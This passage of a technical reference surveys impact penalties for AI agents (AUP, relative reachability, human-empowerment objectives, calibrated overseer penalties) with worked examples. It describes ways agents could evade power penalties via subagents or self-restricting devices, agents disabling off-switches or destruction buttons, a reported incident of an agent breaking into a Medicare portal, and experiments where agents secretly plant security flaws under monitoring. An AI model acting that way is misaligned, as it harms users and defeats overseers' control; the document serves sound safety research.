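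The reader's point about losses helps only if the agent depends on what it destroys. Blowing up the Earth would also destroy a machine standing on it, so a penalty that counts losses would be large, but the contaminated water might not affect the machine at all. Whether the first premise holds therefore depends partly on how often catastrophes come from negligence rather than a contest for control, which Turner's theorems don't address. One reviewer who liked the conjecture accepted this limitation and wanted researchers to focus on catastrophes that an AI causes intentionally, not on guaranteeing that it never makes a mistake.

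The second premise also has a logical problem. A commenter compared the conjecture to saying that people teleported to the Moon tend to die because they lack oxygen. It doesn't follow that they would survive with oxygen, because the cold or the vacuum could still kill them. Similarly, removing the benefits of power might leave other causes of catastrophe in place. The second premise needs the stronger claim that whenever the best plan for a non-evil goal is catastrophic, power is the reason. Turner has said he means this stronger claim.

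### When measured power stays level

The third premise fails if an agent can become more powerful without the penalty rising to match. Turner described how this could happen when the only auxiliary goal is survival. The agent could build a machine that watches its behaviour and intervenes whenever the agent tries to survive longer than it otherwise would have. The agent's measured ability to survive would stay the same, while the agent gained any amount of power to pursue its real goal.

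A commenter on TurnTrout's 2018 post found a way to exploit the comparison with doing nothing. Suppose an agent could take control in 100 steps, and nearly all of its attainable utility would come after that. Each step toward control brings that utility one step closer, which raises it by about 0.4 percent with a discount factor of 0.996. With AUP's default weight, the 100 steps would carry a total penalty of about 0.27. But the agent could first build a device that delays it by one step unless it does nothing at least once during the next 100 steps. The agent would then lose one step whether it paused or kept working, either to the pause itself or to the device. Since acting and waiting would leave it equally far from control, the penalty for each of the 100 steps would be 0.

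Choosing auxiliary goals about people doesn't remove the problem. Another commenter imagined an agent whose auxiliary goals all concerned human behaviour. It could release a second agent that killed everyone and replaced them with robots that behaved as the people would have. The first agent could then achieve its auxiliary goals as easily as before.

Turner proposed an additional check for such tricks. It would give a prohibitive penalty to any action in a plan that didn't make the agent's main goal more attainable than doing nothing would. Building a device that slows the agent down should fail this check. But the check requires the designer to divide plans into small enough actions, and Turner thought it might be too strict. It also wouldn't protect the dog, because running the dog over brings the agent closer to its goal.

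He later proposed replacing the auxiliary goals with the agent's own task, on the grounds that the agent can't become better at its task without becoming better at its task. Let V be the most task reward that the agent could collect from a state. The revised penalty is

λ × max(V after acting − V after a no-op, 0) / (V now − Q(s, no-op))

The numerator includes only gains and leaves out the agent's immediate reward. The denominator is what the agent gives up by doing nothing for one step. In the off-switch world, an agent with this penalty disabled the switch only at weights up to 0.125. With the earlier one-step-ahead version, the agent disabled it at weights up to 1.

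The change removes most of AUP's protection against ordinary side effects. The dog's death, the scratched table and the poisoned planet don't change V unless they affect the task. The earlier formula gave each of them a small penalty, but the new one would usually give 0.

Stuart Armstrong found a problem with the revised penalty too. Suppose the agent is building a subagent that will pursue the same task. If the agent finishes on time, the subagent will restrain the agent for one turn before starting the task. If the agent pauses for a turn and finishes late, the subagent will start at once. The task gets done equally soon either way, so continuing to build carries no penalty. Once the subagent exists, it can keep restricting the agent so that the agent's measured power never changes. Armstrong argued more generally that an agent can lower the penalty by limiting its own future actions.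 Turner largely agreed, but expected a better design to solve the problem.

### Small harms and many agents

The fourth premise would be in doubt even with a perfect measure of power. Turner's conjecture covers a single capable AI and excludes the wider consequences of many people using similar systems. If 100,000 delivery robots each ran over one dog a year, none of them would have gained power, but the total harm would be very large. People could respond by shutting down or redesigning the robots, and a penalty that stops agents from resisting shutdown helps keep that possible. However, the defence leaves out the harm to the dogs already killed.

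### Turner's later reservation about reward

Turner has since added a note to his posts on the conjecture and on AUP, warning that they treat reward functions as though they specified an agent's goals, which he now considers a serious misconception. In reinforcement learning, the training method behind many of these agents, reward determines which of the system's existing tendencies become stronger. A system trained this way may not end up with reward as its goal, just as a dog trained with biscuits to walk beside its owner may come to like doing so.

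This affects the conjecture more than the experiments. The conjecture concerns the best possible policies for a reward function, and a trained system may not follow any of them. It could pursue a goal that its designers never wrote into the reward, and a power penalty included in that reward might not become part of its goal. But most of the agents that Turner and colleagues tested in Damage planned their moves by calculating which would bring the most reward after the penalty, so the reward function did specify their goal.

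Turner has also become less confident that trained systems won't seek reward for its own sake, because language models have read about reward before this kind of training begins. He hadn't fully appreciated this in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary training won't spontaneously produce a system that seeks reward for its own sake.

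## Scoring a change by what other people can still do

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) and relative reachability (RR) both measure what the agent can do. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* criticizes both for this, since the people affected may lose abilities that the agent keeps. A designer could measure those people's abilities directly. In the notation used for AUP, the penalty would be

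penalty(s, a) = Σₕ wₕ × (1/k) × Σᵢ max(Vₕᵢ(s, no-op) − Vₕᵢ(s, a), 0)

Here h is a person, wₕ is that person's weight, and i is one of k goals the person might have. Vₕᵢ(s, a) is how much reward person h would collect for goal i after the agent takes action a. The formula counts only losses and uses the stepwise baseline, but a designer could change either choice.

AUP calculates its Q-values as if the agent will pursue each goal as well as possible. V depends on what another person can and would do, so the agent needs a model of people's behaviour as well as of the world.

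### The dog, the storeroom and the wall

The following figures use invented numbers to apply the formula to the killed dog, the person locked in a storeroom and the wall painted yellow. The dog's owner can rearrange the yard as freely as the robot can. The person in the painted room can rearrange everything except the paint. If the storeroom were unlocked, the person inside could go to any of ten rooms, including the storeroom.

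Random goals again give each state a reward between 0 and 1. In the last column, each person instead has ten everyday goals, each worth 1 if they can achieve it and 0 if they can't. Three of the owner's goals need the dog. Each of the locked-in person's goals needs a different room. None of the goals in the painted-room case concerns colour.

| Change | Agent's loss, random goals | Person's loss, random goals | Person's loss, everyday goals |
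|---|---|---|---|
| Killing the dog | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.30 |
| Locking the person in | 0 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| Painting the wall | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |

In the dog and wall cases, measuring the person's abilities instead of the agent's makes no difference by itself. The penalty becomes sensible only when it uses goals the person might really have, and those goals would improve AUP in the same way.

The storeroom is different. The robot has the key and the person doesn't, so the person's loss is large even with random goals.

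The penalty can also depend on how long the person stays locked in. Suppose a free person collects a reward of 1 per step, with a discount factor of 0.996, for a discounted total of 250. Sixty steps of confinement lower the total by about 53, and a thousand steps lower it by about 245. The forecast has to include the robot's plan to open the door to distinguish these cases. In an inaction rollout, the robot never opens it, so the penalty would be 250 in both.

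### Leaving the key for the next person

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, tested a reward of this kind. In their basic setup, the agent finishes its task before anyone else acts. When it finishes in state s, it receives an extra reward of

γ × α × Σ P(V) × V(s)

Each V is one possibility for how much reward somebody will collect from s, and P(V) is its probability. The weight α is a "caring coefficient". If γ is 1 and every V describes the agent's own future tasks, the formula becomes the simple future-task reward of Krakovna and colleagues.

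The formula rewards the agent for helping as well as for avoiding harm. One version counts only losses by capping V(s) at what the person could have collected from the starting state. Another version counts only the possibility with the lowest value.

These choices lead to different behaviour in an example where an agent plays with a doll and then leaves it for others, who enter at different places. If the agent is scored on the average, it leaves the doll close to most of them. If it is scored on the lowest value, it minimizes the distance for whoever is farthest away. If only losses count, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make it harder for one of them to reach.

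In another version of the test, two agents work at the same time. Both have to build a box in a factory with only one key. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and the second agent receives a further penalty of 100 if it can't finish.

| Weight on the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
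| above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

At the lowest weights, the first agent leaves with the key. Returning it would leave the first agent 1 worse off and the second 90 better off, so the first agent returns it once the weight exceeds 1/90. Above a weight of 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first, which leaves the first 8 worse off and the second 8 better off. An AUP agent would have little reason to return a key that it was carrying and could still use.

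In the experiment, the first agent has correct information about the second agent's rewards and behaviour. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open how to obtain this information in a realistic setting, and they acknowledge that different people's rewards may be on very different scales. The basic version can also give the agent a reason never to finish, because the penalty for harming others comes only at the end. They prove that this doesn't happen if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and the agent can always finish.

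*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to symbolic planning, in which a program uses explicit facts and rules to search for a sequence of actions. It defines side effects by how a plan affects the agency of other agents, and avoids them by finding the plan with the lowest total penalty. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* (2022) covers versions that preserve facts, other agents' policies or other agents' goals.

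One of their test problems shows how these versions can differ. A truck has to reach a factory, and it leaks oil on every square it crosses. Animals can't enter oiled squares. Suppose the shortest route cuts the animals off from a lake. A planner that minimizes changed facts would take that route because it puts oil on the fewest squares. A planner that preserves goals would take a longer route that leaves the animals some way to the water. One that preserves policies would also try to keep the animals' usual path open.

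### Imagining oneself in the other person's place

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, tried to avoid the need for information about other people's rewards. Their agent learns Q-values for random reward functions, as in AUP, and then asks what those values would be if it stood where the other person is. It adds an empathy term to its reward:

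(1/N) × Σᵢ [Qᵢ(s_other, a) − Qᵢ(s_other, no-op)]

Here N is the number of random reward functions, and s_other is the situation as seen from the other person's position. The agent also receives a penalty for actions that reduce its own attainable utility.

The six small test worlds are based on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step. It can smash adjacent vats, and if it walks into one, it stays trapped for the rest of the episode. This lets it experience how little a trapped person can do.

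The results below come from three of the worlds and show the average over the last 100 training episodes.

| Situation | Task reward only | With own-power penalty | With empathy term | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty vat in the way: vats left whole | 4% | 99.5% | 0.7% | 99% |
| Person in a vat in the way: people rescued | 99% | 0.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Person in a vat off the route: people rescued | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

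Without the own-power penalty or the empathy term, the agent smashed the vat in its way and accidentally rescued the person inside. The own-power penalty made it walk around the vat and leave the person there. Only the empathy term made the agent take a detour to rescue someone, but it gave the agent no reason to spare an empty vat.

The method works here because the agent and the trapped person would be equally helpless in the vat. In the storeroom, a robot that imagined itself in the person's place might imagine still having its own key, and would then see almost no loss. A wheeled robot might similarly overestimate how much a flight of stairs limits a person who can climb them. Tong and colleagues present using the agent's own experience as an advantage because it doesn't require other people's rewards. But the method then assumes that the person has the agent's abilities instead of modeling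 the person.

### Measuring people's power in bits

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose making human power the agent's whole objective. Their agent doesn't try to learn what anyone wants. It considers many goals a person might have, each of which is to reach some set of states, and estimates how likely the person is to achieve each one. With their suggested settings, a person's power is

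power = log₂ Σ (chance of achieving the goal)²

A person who can reliably choose among ten rooms scores log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and a person locked in one room scores 0. Squaring the chances favours reliable choices. Someone who chooses between two certain outcomes scores 1 bit. Someone who chooses between two coin tosses has four possible outcomes, each with a chance of 1/2 if they choose that toss. Squaring each chance gives 1/4, so the score is log₂ (4 × 1/4) = 0 bits.

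The chances depend on how well the person chooses. The researchers show that, under these settings, an agent would offer one person a menu of about eᵝ − 1 distinct outcomes, where β measures how consistently the person picks what they want. That is about 19 options when β = 3 and about 147 when β = 5. An agent that overestimated the person's judgment would therefore offer far too many options and count them as an increase in the person's power.

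In an experiment in a small grid world, a locked door separated a person from a goal that the robot didn't know about. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and then moved out of the way. This is good evidence that the objective can produce useful help in a simple world with one person. The experiment didn't test conflicts between people or mistakes in the robot's model of them.

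The objective can also lead to behaviour that people would not want. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, the later paper by Heitzig and Potham, finds that for most settings the agent would disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate, or gain more power than the people it serves, for example by doing research only it can understand. The paper mentions using human power as a constraint on some other task instead. This would be closer to a side-effect penalty, but the paper warns that the agent may then have no acceptable plan.

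### Weighing one person against another

An agent that measures several people's abilities has to decide when one person's gain makes up for another's loss. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* combines them with

total power = −log₂ Σₕ 2^(−ξ × powerₕ)

The parameter ξ determines how strongly the formula protects people with little power. If two people have 1 bit each and ξ is 1, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the agent takes away one person's last bit, that person's term rises to 1, as much as the whole original sum, so no gain for the other person can make up for it.

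This protection weakens in larger groups. With three people, the sum starts at 1.5. Taking one person's last bit and making the other two extremely powerful lowers the sum to nearly 1, so total power rises. Protecting one person's last bit against gains for a million others would require a ξ of about 20. At that level, the result depends almost entirely on whoever has the least power.

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied assistants that consider only one person. They generated 400 small grid worlds, each with a user, an assistant that could move boxes, and a bystander with separate goals. One kind of assistant maximized the user's empowerment, and another inferred the user's goal and helped with it. They measured the bystander's empowerment over the next three steps.

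| What the assistant can do | Bystander loses power: user's empowerment | Bystander loses power: user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| move any box | 31% | 58% |
| move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The goal-inferring assistant often froze the bystander when the user was nearby. The researchers suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that made the user's goal harder to reach.

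Yang and colleagues point out that reachability measures can miss the harm of taking control away from a person. If an assistant decides which doors open, that person could still end up in any room, but their own actions no longer determine which one.

However, their percentages depend on the baseline, which is an assistant that acts at random. In one layout, the bystander starts out trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant leaves the box in place. This counts as a loss because a random assistant would sometimes move the box. With a no-op baseline, the bystander would remain trapped in both cases, so there would be no penalty.

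The researchers also tried maximizing the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's empowerment, the new objective increased it in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward, and weighting the two equally was arbitrary.

### Interfering on someone's behalf

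Caring about one person can give the agent a reason to restrict another. In an example from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses the second agent's garden. The second agent loses 20 whenever someone walks through the garden. If the first agent gives this loss a weight of 1, it walks around the garden. If the weight is 10, it also builds a fence that forces the third agent to take the longer path. The first agent loses 50 by building the fence but values keeping the third agent out at 10 × 20 = 200.

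The fence might be what everyone wants, but the formula would also score it favourably if the third agent had a right to cross. The formula contains only gains, losses and weights, so a designer who wants the agent to respect those rights has to add them separately.

With a starting-state baseline, the agent may also try to stop people from spending their savings or selling their house. The losses-only version in *Be Considerate* uses this baseline, but its basic setup can't reveal the problem because nobody else acts until the agent has finished. Maximizing human power can also lead to interference. Heitzig and Potham's agent would sometimes delay carrying out an irreversible order to ask for confirmation, and would withhold dangerous tools from people it expected to harm themselves. It would eventually obey the order, since people who can't make irreversible choices also have less power.

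### Penalizing the ability to harm someone

A forecast of what people can do may not change until the agent does something to them. For example, a robot with the only key to an open storeroom could lock someone in at any moment, but until it does, that person can still do everything they could before.

*The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) studies teams of artificial agents. It defines one agent's power over another as how much the first could lower the second's reward by choosing the most harmful action for a single step. Each agent then receives a penalty, with weight λ, for the power that others have over it.

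In the researchers' smallest example, an agent can choose a safe reward of 2 or a risky reward of 3 that its partner can reduce to 0. The risky choice gives the partner a power of 3, so with a penalty weight of λ it is worth 3 − 3λ. The agent chooses safety when λ is above 1/3. The researchers apply the penalty in every situation, including after a partner has failed, because otherwise agents would go back to relying on that partner. In a cooking game, both of their training methods reduced power compared with training on task reward alone.

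Li and Dennis have each agent protect itself. A designer could reverse the penalty so that the agent loses reward for having power over people. The robot would then have a reason to give the person a key before anything went wrong. But a single-step measure would miss a robot two steps from the door. The measure also counts only the difference between the harmful action and the agent's normal behaviour, so an agent that always harms someone equally has no power over them by this definition.

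### Harm that takes away no ability

Some harms leave people able to do everything they could do before. If a household robot reads its owner's diary, the owner can still go anywhere and pursue the same plans. The same is true of a person who has been frightened or in pain and has fully recovered. A penalty based on what people can do would be zero for these harms unless the goals it considers included privacy or freedom from pain.

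Adding such goals solves the problem only for harms the designer thought of. Using every conceivable goal would bring back the trouble with air molecules.

The designer also has to decide who counts. In the earlier calculation, the dog's death matters only because its owner has plans for it. A stray dog's death would add nothing to the penalty unless the dog were counted as one of the affected parties, in which case its death would take away everything it could do. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues allow designers to count animals and even suggest including processes such as climate and waterways. Heitzig and Potham consider only humans and expect disputes about who counts as human.

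### A goal revealed only afterwards

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, take a different approach. The agent begins with only an imperfect idea of what people want, and learns their true goal at a later step. A side effect is bad to the extent that it lowers how well the agent can do on that goal. If people reveal the goal at step T, the agent should maximize

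Σ γᵗ × R̄(sₜ) + γᵀ × average of V_R(s_T)

The sum covers the steps before T, and R̄ is the average reward over the goals people might have. V_R(s_T) is the most reward the agent could collect for goal R once it knows the goal. The agent can't tell the goals apart before step T, so it does best by collecting high average reward while staying able to pursue whichever goal people reveal.

If people can get what they want by asking the agent, its inability to do something is a loss to them, which is a reason to measure the agent's abilities when people are the ones who matter. If there is a 30 percent chance that the owner will want the robot to bring the dog inside, killing the dog makes the robot unable to do what the owner wants in 30 percent of cases. The loss from painting the wall is only as large as the chance that its colour will matter.

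In the storeroom case, the agent's abilities again differ from the person's. The robot can open the door as soon as it learns that the person wants to leave, so the second part of the formula barely changes. The time the person has already spent locked in counts only if R̄ penalizes it.

The account also assumes that the agent will adopt the revealed goal. Copying a network password then counts as an improvement, because it lets the agent do more for almost any goal people might reveal. The account therefore supports penalizing lost abilities but gives no reason to penalize gains in power.

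## The test cases applied to a software agent

Krakovna and colleagues mention an agent that has to remove a computer virus and should not delete other files along the way. A similar task can bring all the test cases together. Suppose an agent has to free disk space on a server that several people share. Purging expired logs would be enough, but the agent could also:

- delete a colleague's only dataset
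- create an administrator token for itself, which would give it full control of the server
- cancel another user's scheduled job, whose report would take up space
- rescue a file from automatic deletion, collect a reward for the rescue and then delete the file
- read private files and change nothing

### The server in numbers

The example and its figures are this reference's own. The assumptions are:

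- The logs, the dataset, the job's report and the rescued file each either exist or don't. The agent can get rid of any of them, or prevent the report, but can't undo this.
- The agent's own folders have 100 possible arrangements, and it can move freely between them.
- The system settings are either standard or changed. The agent needs the token to change them, and it can create the token only now.
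- The agent is so patient that time doesn't matter.

The server has 2⁴ × 100 × 2 = 3,200 states, and the agent can reach 1,600 of them without the token. The server's features have 8 + 100 + 2 = 110 values in total.

All penalties compare the action with doing nothing for one step and include a forecast that lasts until the job would have finished. RR counts only losses, while AUP also counts gains. The table shows AUP's penalty divided by the scale. The task-related goals are to analyse the dataset, send out the report, return the rescued file to its owner, install a software update and tidy the agent's own folders. Each is worth 1 if the agent can achieve it and 0 if it can't. Only the update requires the token.

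| Action | RR, exact states | RR over features | AUP, random goals | AUP, task-related goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purge the expired logs | large (0.25) | small (0.009) | small (0.0006) | none |
| Delete the dataset | large (0.25) | small (0.009) | small (0.0006) | large (0.25) |
| Create the token | none | none | small (0.0003) | large (0.25) |
| Cancel the job | large (0.25) | small (0.009) | small (0.0006) | large (0.25) |
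| Delete the rescued file | large (0.25) | small (0.009) | small (0.0006) | large (0.25) |
| Read private files | none | none | none | none |

Deleting either the logs or the dataset makes 800 of the 3,200 states and one of the 110 feature values unreachable. The first three penalties are therefore the same for deleting useless logs as for deleting irreplaceable research data. Penalties based on the task-related goals differ between the two, because one of those goals needs the dataset and none needs the logs.

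**Token.** The agent loses nothing by creating the token, so neither version of RR penalizes it. If RR counted gains as well, the penalty would be 0.50 over exact states and 0.009 over features. The feature penalty would be small because, for a random goal, the best of 1,600 states is almost as good as the best of 3,200.

**Scheduled job.** Cancelling the job removes the states in which the report exists. The comparison with doing nothing matters because, if the job permanently overwrote last month's report, a starting-state baseline would count the overwriting as a loss and give the agent a reason to cancel the job.

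**Rescued file.** AUP compares deleting the rescued file with doing nothing at that point, which would keep the file safe, so the deletion counts as a loss. If the baseline were instead a world in which the agent had never acted, AUP would penalize keeping the file, which would give the agent a reason to delete it. Even without that incentive, the agent has a reason to delete the file because doing so frees disk space, so the penalty for deletion still has to outweigh that benefit.

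**Private files.** If the files contain no passwords and the description of the server leaves out the agent's memory, reading the files makes no state unreachable and no goal easier or harder to achieve. All four penalties are therefore zero, although the owners of the files have lost their privacy.

### What the agent would do

Suppose freeing enough space earns a reward of 1, the task's discount factor is 0.996, and deleting the dataset frees the space sooner than purging the logs. The table uses Turner and colleagues' weights, 0.2 for RR and 0.67 for AUP. The last column gives the number of extra steps the agent would spend purging the logs to spare the dataset.

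| Penalty | Reduction in reward for deleting the dataset | Reduction in reward for purging the logs | Extra steps the agent accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR, exact states | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| RR over features | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0 |
| AUP, random goals | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0 |
| AUP, task-related goals | 0.17 | 0 | 45 |

With the first three penalties, the agent would delete the dataset to save one step. A larger weight wouldn't make it choose the logs instead, because the penalties for both actions would rise equally.

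RR over exact states discourages the agent from deleting the dataset as well as the logs, but this protection can almost disappear as the agent does the cleanup that people asked for. Suppose the expired logs are in ten folders, and the description tracks each folder separately. If the agent deletes the dataset before purging any folders, the penalty is 0.25. But each folder it purges halves the number of states it can still reach, and so halves the number it could lose by deleting the dataset. After it has purged all ten, the penalty for deleting the dataset is 0.25/1,024, or about 0.0002.

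When the penalty is computed over features, the penalty for deleting the dataset doesn't depend on how many folders the agent has already purged. When it is computed over random goals, it grows from about 0.000001 to 0.001 as the agent purges more folders, because losing half of the options matters more when few are left.

The task-related goals work best in this example because they refer to the right things. A designer who doesn't know about the dataset might use a more general goal, such as being able to open any file a user requests. If the server holds 10,000 files and each is equally likely to be requested, losing the dataset lowers the value of that goal by only 0.0001.

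### The Medicare portal

An incident in June 2026 resembled the case of the private files. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*, an OpenAI agent was looking for public data on government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, early on 19 June, Australian time.

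The agent got the server to run instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or credentials, deleted data or set up lasting access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation unacceptable, and Australia opened an investigation, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

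The test file is a change the agent made, but a tiny one. If the agent could also have deleted the file, undiscounted RR would be zero. Reading the other files would add nothing to the penalty.

The agent gained power when it became able to run instructions on the server, but AUP might not have penalized this. Like the network password in a text file, the flaw was there all along, so a penalty that assumes the best possible policy would count the ability to exploit it as power the agent already had. A penalty based on what the agent had learned to do would be more likely to increase when the agent discovered the flaw.

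Fear of being caught would also have been a weak deterrent, because a forecast covering the agent's next few steps would have ended long before anyone responded. Information Age reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, and staff there noticed the message the next day.

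OpenAI also disclosed an incident that more closely resembles the administrator token case. TechRadar reports that agents found an exposed access key linked to a health reporting system in Victoria and retrieved configuration information and aggregate survey statistics.

### What each measure has to calculate

Exact RR compares every pair of states. Even the small server, with 3,200 states, has about 10 million pairs. A server with 1,000 files, each either kept or deleted, has about 10³⁰¹ states.

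AUP needs value estimates only for the goals that the designer chooses. With 30 goals, the small server requires 30 × 3,200 = 96,000 state values, or 96,000 for each action if the agent stores Q-values. No computer could store a separate value for each of a real server's 10³⁰¹ states, so AUP would need a model that estimates values for situations the agent has never encountered. Turner and colleagues expect AUP to scale relatively smoothly because it only has to learn Q-values. They also speculate that when the agent can observe only part of its surroundings, a few goals related to its work would be enough.

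RR can save work in the same way by tracking fewer targets. With features as targets, it needs 110 × 3,200 = 352,000 values. With thirty of the representative states that Krakovna and colleagues suggest, it would need about as many estimates as AUP with thirty auxiliary goals. The amount of work therefore depends mostly on the number of targets, not on whether they are states or rewards.

Both measures also need a forecast of what happens if the agent does nothing. On a shared server, that means predicting which jobs will run and what other users will do.

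### Replacing attainable utility with overseers' scores

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* avoids most of these calculations. Its method, Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), keeps the form of the AUP penalty but replaces attainable utility with scores from a group of overseers. An overseer can be a smaller language model, a simple rule or anything else that gives an action a number. For every decision:

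1. The agent proposes several actions and rates how useful each one is. One of them is a cautious default, such as doing nothing.
2. Each overseer scores every proposed action.
3. CCO adds up the differences between the overseers' scores for an action and their scores for the default:

   penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, default)|

4. It selects the action with the highest usefulness − λ × penalty.
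5. After learning whether the action did harm, it adjusts the weight:

   new λ = λ + η × (harm − target)

Here qᵢ is an overseer's score, η determines how quickly the weight changes, and harm is between 0 and 1. The designer chooses the target, the average harm to allow. CCO does not divide the penalty by a scale, because λ adjusts to the penalty's size.

CCO could penalize reading private files, which none of the four measures in the table penalizes. An overseer that checks which files the agent opens could give a low score to any access that the task doesn't require. The designer still has to think of this check in advance, and the overseer has to see what the agent opened.

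CCO also keeps AUP's absolute difference, so if the overseers consider an action safer than the default, its higher scores add to the penalty just as lower ones would.

### How the weight changes

The following example, again this reference's own, uses a target of 5 percent and η = 0.3. Deleting a dataset counts as a harm of 1. Every time the disk fills up, the agent has the same three options, with a new dataset to delete:

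| Option | Usefulness | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Wait (default) | 0 | 0 |
| Purge logs | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Delete a dataset | 1 | 1.8 |

If the weight starts at 0.1, purging logs scores 0.69 and deleting a dataset scores 0.82, so the agent deletes the dataset. The harm raises the weight by 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285, to 0.385. Deleting now scores 0.31 and purging 0.66, so the agent purges logs.

But each harmless decision lowers the weight by 0.015. After 14 of them, the weight has fallen to 0.175 and deleting becomes the better option again. From then on, the agent deletes one dataset every 20 decisions, which is the rate the target allows. CCO is working as designed, but an administrator would be unlikely to accept the result.

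### What the guarantee covers

The paper proves an upper limit on the average harm over the first n decisions:

average harm ≤ target + ((λ_safe − λ_start)/η + 1)/n

λ_start is the initial weight, and λ_safe is a weight at which the agent always chooses the default. In the example, λ_safe is 7, because purging logs then scores no higher than waiting. The limit is 29 percent for the first 100 decisions and 7.4 percent for the first 1,000. The agent does much better than this at first, deleting six datasets in 100 decisions.

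The proof holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, because they don't have to follow any pattern. It requires a default that never does harm. It also requires every other proposal to receive a penalty above zero, because no weight can stop a harmful action that the overseers score exactly like the default.

The guarantee covers an average, so it gives little protection against a rare disaster. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* recommends separate monitoring for such cases.

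CCO also depends on the harm appearing in its feedback. Random errors in the feedback even out over time, but consistent ones don't. If nobody notices that the agent has read private files, CCO records no harm and lowers the weight.

Late reports also weaken the guarantee. If the harm from a decision can be discovered up to D decisions later, the limit rises by D/n. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day and people need 54 days to discover harm, as in the Medicare case. Then D is 54,000, and D/n falls below 1 percentage point only after 5.4 million decisions, or almost 15 years.

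### Tests on language-model agents

The researchers first tested CCO on the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs with tests that check whether a fix works. For each bug, an agent running on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes with different amounts of effort. The least thorough fix was the default. Half the time, the agent received a secret instruction to plant a security flaw in the most thorough fix.

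Ten overseers, each a separate call to the weaker model Claude Haiku 4.5, scored every fix for anything suspicious. They received the fix and four random files from the project, but no information about what kind of flaw to expect.

| Setting | Selected fixes from a sabotaged attempt | Bugs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| CCO, 1% target | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| CCO, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
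| CCO, 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| CCO, 20% target | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| CCO, 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough fix | 55.0% | 29.0% |

Sabotage rates were close to the targets, but this is not strong evidence that the overseers recognized the flaws. Poor overseers can also meet a target if the weight rises until the agent mostly chooses the default. The share of bugs solved is a better measure of how well the overseers distinguished good fixes from bad ones, and it improved only modestly. With the 5 percent target, the agent solved 2.3 percentage points more of the bugs than with the default alone, out of a possible gain of 17 points. Some of the bugs solved without oversight may have had sabotaged fixes.

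In a simpler version of the test, where the agent sabotaged 30 percent of its best fixes, the 5 percent target blocked about 79 percent of the attempts, but the agent fell back on the default in two thirds of all cases.

CCO adapted well when the risk changed. The researchers raised the chance of sabotage from 20 to 80 percent partway through and later lowered it. With a 5 percent target, CCO let through 6.1 percent during the dangerous period, compared with 18.2 percent for a majority vote with an adjustable threshold.

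The second test used two text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that tests whether agents behave ethically while pursuing a goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games, and five Haiku overseers each judged one concern, such as harm or honesty. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, CCO with a 15 percent target lowered the violation rate from 21.5 to 12.7 percent without reducing the reward. In *Pendragon Rising*, a 10 percent target lowered it from 30 to 8.2 percent, while the agent kept about three quarters of its reward.

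The experiment used separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 to determine what counted as a violation, and the default was the action with the fewest violations by that measure. The experiment therefore assumes that a reasonably good detector of harm already exists.

### A direct comparison with AUP

The researchers also compared CCO with ordinary AUP in a grid world where an agent must cross a field without harming the animals. There are many animals in summer and few in winter. Both methods used the same penalty, based on attainable utility for eight auxiliary goals, one per species. They differed only in whether the penalty's weight stayed at 0.2 or adjusted to the harm observed.

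CCO earned a total reward of 70 and AUP earned 62 when each caused harm on about 23 percent of steps. In one 70-step winter run, the AUP agent stood still for up to 33 steps in a row and visited 19 squares, while the CCO agent visited 36. The CCO agent harmed 55 animals in that run, and the AUP agent harmed 19.

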